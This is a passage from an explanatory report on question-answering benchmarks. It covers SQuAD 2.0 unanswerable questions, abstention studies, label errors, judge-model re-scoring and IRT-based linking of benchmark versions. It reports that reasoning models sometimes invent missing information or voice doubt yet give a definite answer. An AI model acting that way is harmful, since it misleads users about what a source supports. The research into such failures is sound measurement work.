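The low score on the easiest questions may be a side effect of how Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to make SQuAD 2.0 difficult. They required every passage to contain a plausible answer of the right type, so a model had little chance to learn to abstain when a passage contains no candidate. The entailment training included cases where a text leaves a claim undecided. When Sulem and colleagues merged that category with "supports", the score on the easiest questions was only 47.2.

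Yatskar also found that models transferred poorly between datasets. A BiDAF++ model trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 34.3 F1 on QuAC, compared with 60.6 for one trained on QuAC, and 41.4 on CoQA, compared with 67.6 for one trained on CoQA. On SQuAD 2.0, a QuAC model scored 25.4 and a CoQA model scored 38.1, both below the 50.1 a model would get by always abstaining. These results reflect more than the ability to abstain, because QuAC and CoQA questions often depend on earlier turns in the conversation and may require a "yes" or "no" answer. Training on SQuAD 2.0 first still improved scores by about 2 points on each conversational dataset.

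### General-purpose models and AbstentionBench

General-purpose language models can abstain in their own words, and people ask them questions that are unanswerable for many reasons. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, that together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Other datasets in the benchmark cover questions that nobody can answer yet, false premises, matters of opinion, outdated information and unclear requests.

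The researchers also made new unanswerable questions from mathematics and science tests by deleting the information before the final question. They tested 20 language models and used one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each response was an abstention. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out a false assumption. The judge was correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

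Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall, but on FQuAD 2.0 the larger CamemBERT abstained correctly much more often than the smaller one. Both CamemBERT models had trained on that dataset's own unanswerable questions, and the larger one may have learned their patterns better.

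Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The study compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, even though s1.1 answered more of the answerable ones correctly.

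Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but it abstained about as often as before on one mathematics dataset and less often on another. The models sometimes invented the missing information, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that training which rewards only correct answers teaches models to always answer. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had no consistent effect.

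The finding rests mainly on two reasoning models that are now old, so it may not apply to current ones. A system prompt that described when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often when they should, without much unnecessary abstention. In the 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on about 90% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, but the prompt explicitly allowed abstaining, so the tests do not show how often these models would point out a problem unprompted.

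### A signal inside the model

A model may have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took 4,000 examples, half of them unanswerable, from each of SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepLiQA (which is based on documents that are not on the web).

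As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Lavi and colleagues averaged these numbers over unanswerable examples and subtracted the average over answerable ones:

v = mean activations (unanswerable) − mean activations (answerable)

They did this for many layers and positions in the input, which gave many candidate directions v. They added each one to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable". For a new question with activations h, the score is

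score = h · v / |v|

which measures how far the activations point in that direction. If the score is above a threshold, the method classifies the question as unanswerable.

When the direction and the test questions came from the same dataset, the method classified questions with an average F1 of 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma. A conventional classifier trained on the activations scored higher, at 86.5 and 87.8. On other datasets, though, its recall on unanswerable questions fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

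Choosing a new threshold for each dataset, without changing the direction, removed most of the remaining loss. This suggests that some transfer failures come from a badly placed threshold rather than an inability to recognise missing information. Sulem and colleagues' BERT model may have had the same problem, but they did not test this.

Adding enough of the direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones. The intervention therefore controls how often a model answers, but does not by itself make the model better at telling which questions are answerable.

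The four datasets are also more alike than they seem from their names. For Natural Questions and MuSiQue, the researchers used versions in which unanswerable examples were made by replacing the right paragraph with a similar one, so they did not test the questions that annotators had found unanswerable in the original search data. On false-premise questions that come from online forums and have no passage, the directions achieved an F1 of only 59 to 62, even with a new threshold.

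## What do scores mean when the revised test has errors of its own?

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 learned to abstain on questions labeled unanswerable, but some of those labels are wrong. Of the 100 such development questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted by type, 7 had an answer in the paragraph. On each of these, a system scores 0 for finding the answer and 1 for abstaining.

### The ceiling for a perfect reader

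Unanswerable questions make up 50.1% of the development set. If 7% of them do have an answer, a reader who never makes a mistake loses 0.07 × 50.1, or 3.5 points, and scores 96.5. At the same error rate, the reader loses 3.4 points on the test set, or about 300 of the 8,862 questions.

The calculation assumes that the reader answers these questions instead of guessing the answers in the key, and that it earns full credit on every answerable question. It also assumes that the 100 questions are typical. With such a small sample, the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, which would put the loss between 1.5 and 7 points.

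Some of the answerable questions are faulty too, about 6.1% of them according to the makers' hand check of the first SQuAD. If the reader scored zero on all of these, the ceiling would fall by another 3 points, to about 93.5. That estimate is pessimistic, because most questions have several reference answers and F1 gives partial credit.

The record on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard, 93.2 F1, is just below this range. The last improvement, from 93.0 to 93.2, equals about 18 questions, far fewer than the 300 or so that probably have a wrong label. Wrong labels also lower the human score of 89.5, since people who correctly answered a mislabelled question got no credit for it.

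### Cleaning a sample by hand

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) later looked for a wider range of faults and found many more. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they cleaned samples of 15 benchmarks, including 250 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP. They call the cleaned samples "platinum" benchmarks, meaning tests on which a perfect score is possible.

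The researchers gave every question to several leading language models, then read each question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that contradicted themselves, had an obvious flaw or allowed too many different answers.

| Dataset | Questions removed | Answers corrected | Questions kept | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 86 | 4 | 164 | 36% |
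| HotpotQA | 66 | 6 | 184 | 29% |
| DROP | 41 | 6 | 209 | 19% |

These counts are minimums, because the researchers did not check questions on which every model agreed with the key.

Some of the corrected answers were plainly wrong. The key for one DROP question gave 12 days from 29 September to 10 October instead of 11. A HotpotQA question asked which river a large African bovine bathes in, and the key gave "Buffalo" instead of the Mwabvi.

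The 36% figure for SQuAD 2.0 is compatible with the makers' 7% because the two checks counted different faults. Rajpurkar and colleagues counted only questions labelled unanswerable that did have an answer. Vendrow and colleagues also removed vague questions, such as "What did the Edict do for Huguenots in France?", which has many acceptable answers. Another question they removed was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had made unanswerable by changing "is" to "isn't" in an old question. The label may be correct, but the question makes so little sense that declining to answer it is poor evidence that a model understood the passage.

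Unanswerable questions probably account for most of the removals from SQuAD 2.0. On the platform that hosts the cleaned data, the user masharpe asked in *Grammatical error in squad task 5ad2b72fd7d075001a42a022* about a garbled question the team had kept: "When did Francia discover that the Rhine entered had entered their borders?" A team member replied that its intention was clear and that the passage didn't give the answer. The team member also called SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions "intentionally somewhat confusing" and said the team had removed many of them, "I think a majority". If that is right, and about half the sample was unanswerable, these questions account for more than 62 of the 86 removals.

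### The errors that remained

Vendrow and colleagues tested 24 language models on the samples before and after cleaning. For the original versions, they used GPT-4o to accept answers that meant the same as the reference, so differences in wording should explain few of the errors.

| Dataset | Average error rate before cleaning | Average error rate after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 22.5% | 6.0% |
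| HotpotQA | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| DROP | 11.4% | 3.2% |

On SQuAD 2.0, removing 90 faulty questions reduced the average model's errors from 56.2 to 9.9. The researchers attribute the difference, 82% of the original errors, to the benchmark. That share is probably too high, because it counts every error on a removed question as the benchmark's fault, and a model can also misread a vague question. The average model was marked wrong on about 46 of the 90 faulty questions and received credit for the other 44 or so. Faulty questions therefore lower scores unevenly, because they reward models that happen to agree with the answer key.

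Every model made errors on the cleaned SQuAD 2.0 questions. The two best, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each made 3 errors in 164 questions. OpenAI's o3-mini made 35, but only 2 on HotpotQA and 3 on DROP, so its poor performance was specific to SQuAD 2.0. Four models made no errors on HotpotQA, and one made none on DROP.

When asked "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?", 20 of the 24 models answered with the utility lines. The passage says that contractors must have utility lines marked before they dig, which makes damage less likely. Marking the lines, not digging, prevents the damage, so the correct response is to abstain. The models may have read carelessly, or they may have assumed that the question was badly worded and answered what the writer seemed to mean, as a helpful person might. Even a cleaned benchmark depends on a judgement about whether answering the question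 the writer seemed to mean counts as reading correctly.

Cleaning also uncovered a clear failure that errors in the answer key had hidden. A DROP question asked which of two events happened second, and several models named the first, even after stating the order correctly in their reasoning. The researchers wrote 50 similar questions and asked each with the events in both orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small failed on more than 85% of them, although guessing would be right half the time. The median error rate on the cleaned DROP sample was under 3%, so the average score did not reveal the problem. All the models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may not have this weakness.

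### Correct answers that score zero

A reference answer can be right but too narrow. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 questions from Quoref, DROP, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They discarded 39 because the reference answer was wrong, then judged eight models' answers to the remaining 161. Their judgements had a correlation of only 0.22 with exact match, and 0.40 with token F1 when answers with an F1 of at least 0.5 were counted as correct. For three language models used as judges, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.85.

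However, the sample does not look random. None of Llama 3.1 70B's answers in the sample exactly matched a reference, although the model matched 61% on Quoref and 34% on DROP in the full experiment. The researchers may have drawn mostly questions where the model's answer differed from the reference. If so, the figures overstate how often references are wrong and how poorly exact match works on an ordinary set of questions.

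Reference answers that are too narrow can also give one system a lead over another. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) compares XLNet (94 F1) with a later variant, XLNet-123 (98 F1), on the SQuAD 1.1 development set. The researchers read 100 of the questions on which XLNet-123 scored higher. The two answers were essentially identical in 56 cases, XLNet's answer was correct but missing from the references in 7, and the question was bad in 5. In 68 of the 100 cases, therefore, the higher score did not show better reading.

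F1 can be higher for a less adequate answer than for a more adequate one. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what vote the European Parliament needs to block a proposal. The reference is "a majority", so the more complete answer "a majority of all MEPs" gets zero for exact match and 0.4 for F1. Another question is what makes a computational problem inherently difficult. The answer "significant resources" gets an F1 of 0.57, although it omits that the solution requires them.

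Trivia tournaments let players protest such cases. *Trivia Nerds* proposes the same for reading benchmarks. Teams would submit their systems at the same time, see all the questions and answers afterwards, and contest rulings before the organisers calculated the scores. Because this would reveal the questions, each competition would need a new, smaller test set.

### Training on the test's conventions

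Results from November 2026 show how much a model can gain by learning a benchmark's conventions. Sekharan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three publicly downloadable models on the same 10,000 development questions, of which 4,990 were answerable and 5,010 unanswerable. They then trained the three downloadable models on 87,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 training set, in a single pass, and tested them again.

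The table gives each model's rate on the two types of question, calculated from the published counts. For example, Claude's 3,937 matching answers and 4,584 correct abstentions make 8,521 correct responses out of 10,000.

| Model | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Answerable, matched a reference | Unanswerable, abstained | Overall exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 78.9% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
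| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 84.6% | 88.7% | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 71.7% | 71.1% | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 93.9% | 94.6% | 94.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 72.3% | 60.2% | 66.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 80.9% | 94.0% | 87.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 64.8% | 48.9% | 56.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 93.8% | 88.1% | 90.9 |

After one training pass through SQuAD, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, matched the references 15 points more often than Claude did. It probably learned how much text the crowdworkers usually marked, which Claude had to guess from a general prompt. One pass is unlikely to have made it the better reader. Claude declined to answer only 165 of the answerable questions, so most of its failures on those questions were mismatches with the references.

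Training also cut the 70B Llama model's lead over the other Llama model from 14.5 points to 3.3. Almost all of the remaining lead came from 327 more correct abstentions, since the two models matched the references on almost the same number of answerable questions (4,684 and 4,681).

The trained 70B model's score of 94.2 is higher than the leaderboard's best exact match of 90.9, but the two aren't directly comparable. Leaderboard systems answer secret questions, while the 70B model answered public ones that could have been in the text Meta used to pretrain the Llama models.

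### Two ways of re-scoring

Sekharan and colleagues used two methods to re-score the wrong answers from Claude and Gemini with a judge model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, which had not taken the test.

In Semantic Equivalence Scoring, a judge sees only the reference answers and the model's answer, and scores how closely their meanings agree on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.95 means any differences are minor, while 0.80 to 0.94 means the answer omits or adds something meaningful. This method applies only to answerable questions, so a model still gets no credit for answering a question labelled unanswerable.

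Re-Validation Scoring compares an answer with the passage instead. The judge receives the passage, the question and the answer, but not the references or the label. It decides whether the passage supports the answer and whether the answer is complete. This method also covers answers to questions labelled unanswerable.

Under both methods, exact matches and correct abstentions keep full credit without further checks, and abstentions on answerable questions still score zero. Re-scoring can therefore raise a model's total but never lower it.

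| Scoring rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 85.21 | 86.66 | Gemini by 1.45 |
| Agreement with references, partial credit | 92.81 | 91.67 | Claude by 1.14 |
| Agreement with references, only scores of 0.95 or more | 88.36 | 89.13 | Gemini by 0.77 |
| Support in the passage, partial credit | 97.96 | 98.02 | Gemini by 0.06 |
| Support in the passage, only scores of 0.95 or more | 97.52 | 97.46 | Claude by 0.06 |

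Semantic Equivalence Scoring reversed the ranking because Claude had more answers to re-score (888, compared with Gemini's 599) and gained 7.6 points, while Gemini gained 5.0. But most of Claude's gain came from partial credit. The judge scored 493 of Claude's answers between 0.80 and 0.94, the range for a meaningful omission or addition. Gemini leads again in the third row, which is calculated from the published distribution of scores and counts only answers that the judge rated essentially equivalent. The ranking therefore depends on how much credit to give an answer that says slightly more or less than the crowdworker's.

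Of Claude's 888 non-matching answers, the judge accepted 846 as supported by the passage but only 315 as equivalent to a reference answer. If all 846 counted as correct, Claude's rate on answerable questions would rise from 78.9% to 95.9%, above the trained Llama 3.3 70B's 93.9%. This comparison favours Claude, because the researchers did not re-score the 306 answerable questions that Llama failed.

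### Disputed labels

On questions that SQuAD 2.0 labels unanswerable, the judge also accepted 385 of Claude's 426 answers (90%) and 517 of Gemini's 564 (92%). If it was right about Gemini's answers, at least 10% of the 5,010 labels are wrong. That is more than the 7% the makers found but within the margin of error of their small sample.

A manual check of a different set of disputed questions mostly supported the answer key. Lavi and colleagues, who detect unanswerable questions from a model's activations, read 25 SQuAD 2.0 questions that were labeled unanswerable but that their method had classified as answerable. Only 3 had a wrong label, and 2 more had confusing grammar. The other 20 were errors by the method.

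These results are less contradictory than they seem, because wrong labels account for a larger share of a model's recorded errors when the model makes fewer mistakes of its own. Suppose that 7% of the 5,010 labels are wrong, which is 351 questions, and that every model answers all of those questions. Those 351 answers would be 14% of the 2,558 that the untrained Llama 3 8B gave to questions labelled unanswerable, but 62% of Gemini's and 82% of Claude's.

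Even so, 62% is well below 92%, the share of Gemini's answers that the judge accepted. Either more than 7% of the labels are wrong or the judge was too lenient. Leniency is plausible because a tempting wrong answer in a paragraph can mislead a judge as easily as the model being tested. If gpt-6-luna had interpreted the question about digging a foundation the way 20 of the 24 models tested by Vendrow and colleagues did, it would have accepted "utility lines".

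Sekharan and colleagues caution that they used only one judge and did not check its decisions against human judgments. They treat the accepted answers as cases to examine further, not as proof that the labels are wrong.

Their re-scoring also leaves out the opposite error, in which a model gets credit for abstaining on a question that has an answer. If 7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reader would abstain on 93% of the questions labelled unanswerable. Claude abstained on 91.5% and the trained Llama 3.3 70B on 94.6%. At least 81 of Llama's 4,740 credited abstentions would be mistakes that match the answer key, about half of its 156-question lead over Claude on those questions.

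## How can scores on two versions be put on one scale?

Scores from successive versions of a benchmark cannot show progress by themselves, because the test and the systems change together. If a chart showed nlnet's 90.1 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 followed by BERT's 83.1 on SQuAD 2.0, the line would fall by 7.0 points, even though BERT beat nlnet on both versions.

Both systems took both tests, so the 7.0-point fall from nlnet's score on SQuAD 1.1 to BERT's score on SQuAD 2.0 can be calculated in two ways. nlnet dropped 13.0 points between the versions, and BERT scored 6.0 points more than nlnet on SQuAD 2.0. Alternatively, BERT led nlnet by 1.7 points on SQuAD 1.1 and then dropped 8.7 points on SQuAD 2.0. Progress is 6.0 points by the first calculation and 1.7 by the second, because a point does not mean the same thing on the two versions. Linking places both sets of scores on a common scale, and it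 depends on this kind of overlap between versions.

### Shared questions and shared test-takers

Exam boards have the same problem. They need new questions for every sitting, and they can't assume that this year's candidates are as able as last year's. One solution is to include some of the same questions, called anchor questions, in both versions of the exam. If the new candidates do as well as the old ones on the anchor questions but worse on the rest, the new questions are harder than the ones they replaced. If they also do worse on the anchor questions, the new candidates are weaker.

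Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe a procedure of this kind for the Duolingo English Test. They estimate the difficulty of the questions separately for each quarter of the year, with tens of thousands of questions and hundreds of thousands of test-takers each time. Every quarter's scale has its own zero point and its own unit, so converting it to a reference scale takes two numbers, A and B:

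ability on the reference scale = A × ability on the quarter's scale + B

Suppose three anchor questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the reference scale, but 0, 0.5 and 1 on the new quarter's scale. Multiplying the new difficulties by A = 2 and adding B = −1 gives the reference difficulties. The same calculation converts a test-taker's ability of 0.8 on the new scale to 0.6 on the reference scale.

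Real anchor questions never match exactly, because some become easier or harder relative to the others. The Duolingo procedure finds the A and B that bring the anchors closest together overall, giving more weight to questions that many people answered. It then drops the worst-fitting 10% of anchors and recalculates, up to five times. It also repeats the calculation for 200 plausible sets of estimates to carry the uncertainty in A and B into the final results. Difficulties linked this way correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all four quarters.

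The other solution is to have the same test-takers sit both versions, which is hard to arrange with people but easy with models. Suresh and Rawat (2024), in *GPT takes the SAT*, gave GPT-4 mathematics tests from the SAT, an American college admissions exam, for the years 2008 to 2023. From GPT-4's scores, they estimate that the tests became 71 points easier on a scale from 200 to 800. Students' average scores fell by 36 points over the same period, so they estimate the real decline in students' performance at 107 points.

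That conclusion holds only if a paper that is easier for GPT-4 is also easier for students by the same amount. More generally, a shared test-taker is a good anchor only if it resembles the test-takers whose scores need linking. The earlier comparison on exam questions gives little support for this assumption about GPT-4, since models and students often found different questions hard. Some of the papers may also have been in GPT-4's training data, because the researchers collected them from public websites.

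### Ability and difficulty in one formula

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. Discrimination is how steeply that probability rises with ability near that point, so a question with a high a can separate test-takers of slightly different ability.

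The expected score on a test is the average of these probabilities. For example, an old version might have three questions with difficulties of −2, −1 and 0, and a new one three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.5, all with a discrimination of 1. A system with an ability of 1 answers the old questions correctly with probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, for an expected score of 85.5 out of 100. On the new questions, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.38, for an expected score of 66.3. This drop of 19.2 points is about as large as DocQA + ELMo's, even though the system's ability is the same on both versions.

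| Ability | Expected score on the old version | Expected score on the new version | Drop, to the nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 66.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 81.9 | 12 |
| 3 | 97.6 | 91.7 | 6 |

The drop shrinks from 19 points to 6 as ability rises, much as it did on SQuAD between 2018 and 2020, even though the questions stay equally hard. We would therefore expect a shrinking drop if systems simply improved on a scale common to both versions. Raising ability from 1 to 2 also adds about 8 points on the old version but nearly 16 on the new one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this point in general terms in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They treat a benchmark score as an average over question difficulties, so a different mix of difficulties can widen, narrow or even reverse the gap between two models.

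A score from the new version alone is not enough to separate ability from difficulty. An expected score of 66.3 could come from an ability of 1 on the new questions or about −0.2 on the old ones. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference θ − b. Anchors remove this ambiguity by holding some abilities or difficulties fixed across both versions.

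### IRT studies of reading benchmarks

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) introduced the method to the evaluation of language systems and argued that questions every system gets right or every system gets wrong provide no useful information about the systems. Two 2021 studies applied the method to reading benchmarks on a large scale.

Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, analysed the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard using 161 systems' answers to all 11,873 development questions, about 1.9 million responses. To test their item response theory (IRT) models, they hid a tenth of the responses and predicted whether each was correct. The IRT models predicted this better than logistic regression did, even when the regression could use the wording of the questions and passages.

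They then compared two ways of ranking the systems, by estimated ability and by average exact match. They drew two separate samples of questions, ranked the systems on each sample using both methods, and measured how well each method's two rankings agreed. Rankings by ability agreed better at every sample size, from 16 questions to 4,096. The advantage was modest, and greatest for small samples.

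IRT also helped find faulty questions. A question has negative discrimination if weaker systems answer it correctly more often than stronger ones, which should not happen with a sound question. The researchers read 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, and found many more errors among those with negative discrimination than among those with high discrimination. However, they agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. Questions with negative discrimination would make bad anchors, because the strongest models would seem to have lost ability on them.

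*Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) put 29 datasets on one scale. The team trained 18 models on each dataset and recorded every model's answers at five stages of training, which gave 90 answers per question. Their formula adds a third parameter for the chance that a weak model is right by luck. SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA were among the five datasets with the hardest questions. Datasets in which the model selects a span from the passage were the best at separating strong models from weak ones, possibly because a span is harder to guess than one of four options.

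The hardest datasets were not always the most useful for comparing the best models. For each question, Vania and colleagues measured how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability at the strongest model's level. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most questions where this rise was steep, so further improvement should raise scores on them most. NewsQA had very hard questions, but all the models failed the same 16% or so of them, so those questions don't help compare the models.

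The 29 datasets include one pair of versions, MuTual and its revision MuTual+, which are multiple-choice tests about dialogues. RoBERTa scored 87.8 on MuTual and 77.9 on MuTual+, while people scored 93.8 and 93.0. SQuAD 1.1 is not among the 29 datasets, so neither study links the two versions of SQuAD. Linking them with IRT would require each system's answers to individual questions on both versions, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that often only a benchmark's organisers have such data.

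### A simple link for SQuAD

When only average scores are available, researchers can fit a line through systems that have taken both versions:

g(new) = α + β · g(old)

The function g converts a score to a chosen scale. A common choice is the logit, g(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score written as a fraction between 0 and 1. Scores of 50, 90 and 95 have logits of 0, 2.2 and 2.9. The logit stretches the top of the scale, where large improvements add few points. If β is 1, the new version shifts every system by the same amount on this scale, and if β is above 1, it spreads the systems further apart.

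The table applies this to the seven single models with leaderboard scores on both versions of SQuAD.

| System | Logit on 1.1 | Logit on 2.0 | F1 on 2.0 | F1 on 2.0 estimated from 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF++ | 1.73 | 0.80 | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| DocQA + ELMo | 1.80 | 0.68 | 66.3 | 68.7 |
| nlnet | 2.21 | 1.21 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| BERT | 2.42 | 1.59 | 83.1 | 81.8 |
| SpanBERT | 2.86 | 2.06 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
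| XLNet | 2.97 | 2.10 | 89.1 | 89.5 |
| LUKE | 3.03 | 2.22 | 90.2 | 90.2 |

The best-fitting line is logit(new) = −1.31 + 1.17 × logit(old). Its estimates are all within 2.4 points of the actual scores, whereas subtracting DocQA + ELMo's drop from LUKE's score missed by 14. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.01 to 1.33, which just excludes 1, the slope of a plain shift. Fitting the line to the raw F1 scores gives a slope of 2.24, mostly because scores are crowded near the top of SQuAD 1.1, so the raw slope exaggerates how much SQuAD 2.0 widens the differences between systems.

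### Why the SQuAD link is weak

The logit treats 0 as the lowest possible score, but a system can get 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set by never answering. Abstaining kept up the scores of two weaker systems that were not part of the fit, so both did better than the line predicted. BiDAF-No-Answer scored 62.1 against a predicted 52.9, and DocQA scored 62.3 against a predicted 59.4.

One correction is to measure each SQuAD 2.0 score as a share of the distance from 48.9 to 100 before taking the logit. The estimates for the two weaker systems then improve to 59.5 and 62.8. But the slope rises from 1.17 to 1.56, with an interval from 1.29 to 1.84. Whether we conclude that SQuAD 2.0 spreads systems apart therefore depends on how we treat the floor. The correction also fails for scores below 48.9, which a system that rarely abstains can get, because they have no logit on the corrected scale.

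Another limit is that the line estimates how a design will score after retraining on the new version, so it fails for a frozen model. FLAN, for example, scored 79.5 on SQuAD 1.1. The first line converts that to 56.7 on SQuAD 2.0, but FLAN actually scored 40.9.

The fit also uses only seven systems. Leaving out DocQA + ELMo lowers the slope to 1.10, and leaving out BiDAF++ raises it to 1.23, so the slope depends largely on the two weakest systems. The confidence interval assumes that the systems' deviations from the line are independent, but SpanBERT and LUKE both build on earlier pretrained models and share much of their design. By contrast, the study that repeated SQuAD's data collection ran more than 100 frozen systems on every test set, so it could estimate its slopes precisely.

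### Links between versions of other AI benchmarks

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used the same formula on two newer pairs of tests. The first pair comes from METR, an organisation that estimates the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR replaced version 1.0 of the measure with version 1.1, and seven systems have results on both.

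On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Doubling the time horizon on version 1.0 therefore corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on version 1.1. Six doublings, a 64-fold increase on version 1.0, would be about a 150-fold increase on version 1.1. A trend line that joined the two versions without a link would make progress seem to speed up where they meet.

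The other pair is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For the six systems with scores on both, the slope depended on which g was used.

| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit, a similar scale based on the normal curve | 1.043 |
| Raw percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

On the logit scale, MMLU-Pro appears to shift all systems' scores by about the same amount, while on the percentage scale it seems to widen the gaps between them by a third. Costa considers logit and probit natural choices for scores with a fixed maximum, but not automatically correct. MMLU-Pro changed the question selection, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so a slope near 1 does not prove that the two tests measure the same thing.

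Links from so few systems can miss large distortions. Costa calculated that, for both pairs, the true slope would have to differ from 1 by about 25% for the data to reveal it 80% of the time. The same calculation gives about 22% for the SQuAD line. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 31 shared systems for the METR measure and 23 for MMLU, if the new systems had the same spread of scores and the same noise. Choosing systems from across the whole range of scores would reduce these numbers. The links are also fitted as if the old scores were exact, but errors in those scores tend to make a slope look smaller than it is.

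### When a correction raises scores

In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) used a single model to link two versions of WorkBench. The benchmark tests AI agents on 690 office tasks, such as sending emails and arranging meetings, in a simulated workplace. Its makers corrected the tasks and answer key in 2026. Several of the original instructions used "more than" where the makers had calculated the answer for "less than". In another task, the expected action was to move a meeting to a time the instructions ruled out, so an agent that rightly refused was marked wrong.

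GPT-4 completed 49% of the tasks on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, with the same procedure both times. Because the model did not change, the eight-point gain, about 55 tasks, measures the effect of the corrections. Styles and Miller count 56 tasks whose wording or answer changed, and between 90 and 95 when they also include changes to the data and the grading that could turn a failure into a pass.

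GPT-4's 49% when the old test was run again is higher than the 43% in the original 2024 publication. Much of the difference is probably because the program running the test in 2024 had to extract GPT-4's commands from ordinary text, while the new one receives them in a fixed format. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in 2026. Of the 54.7-point rise since the original result, 6 points come from running the old test again, 8 from correcting it and 40.7 from replacing GPT-4 with Fable 5. On a chart that joined the published scores, the whole rise would appear to come from better models.

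Running one model on both versions is enough to show that they differ, but not to convert other models' scores. A stronger agent would probably gain more than eight points from the corrections, because it would solve more of the faulty tasks once they were fixed. Styles and Miller therefore compare models, 24 in all, only on the 2026 version. Even those comparisons may exaggerate progress, because the tasks have been public since 2024 and newer models could have seen them in training.

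### Linking through many benchmarks

Two versions can also share a scale without any direct comparison, if enough models connect them through other tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the tests, and the researchers left out any with three or fewer. They assume that

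score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in IRT. This is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. To fix the zero point and the unit, they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. With a slope of 1, the formula gives them expected scores of 83 and 93 on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, but 40 and 66 on one with a difficulty of 2. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on the first benchmark and 26 on the second. The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

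The method has particular trouble with new benchmarks, which is where people comparing a revision with the original need it most. When nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to estimate how much better a model must be to do well. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and several of them did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images.

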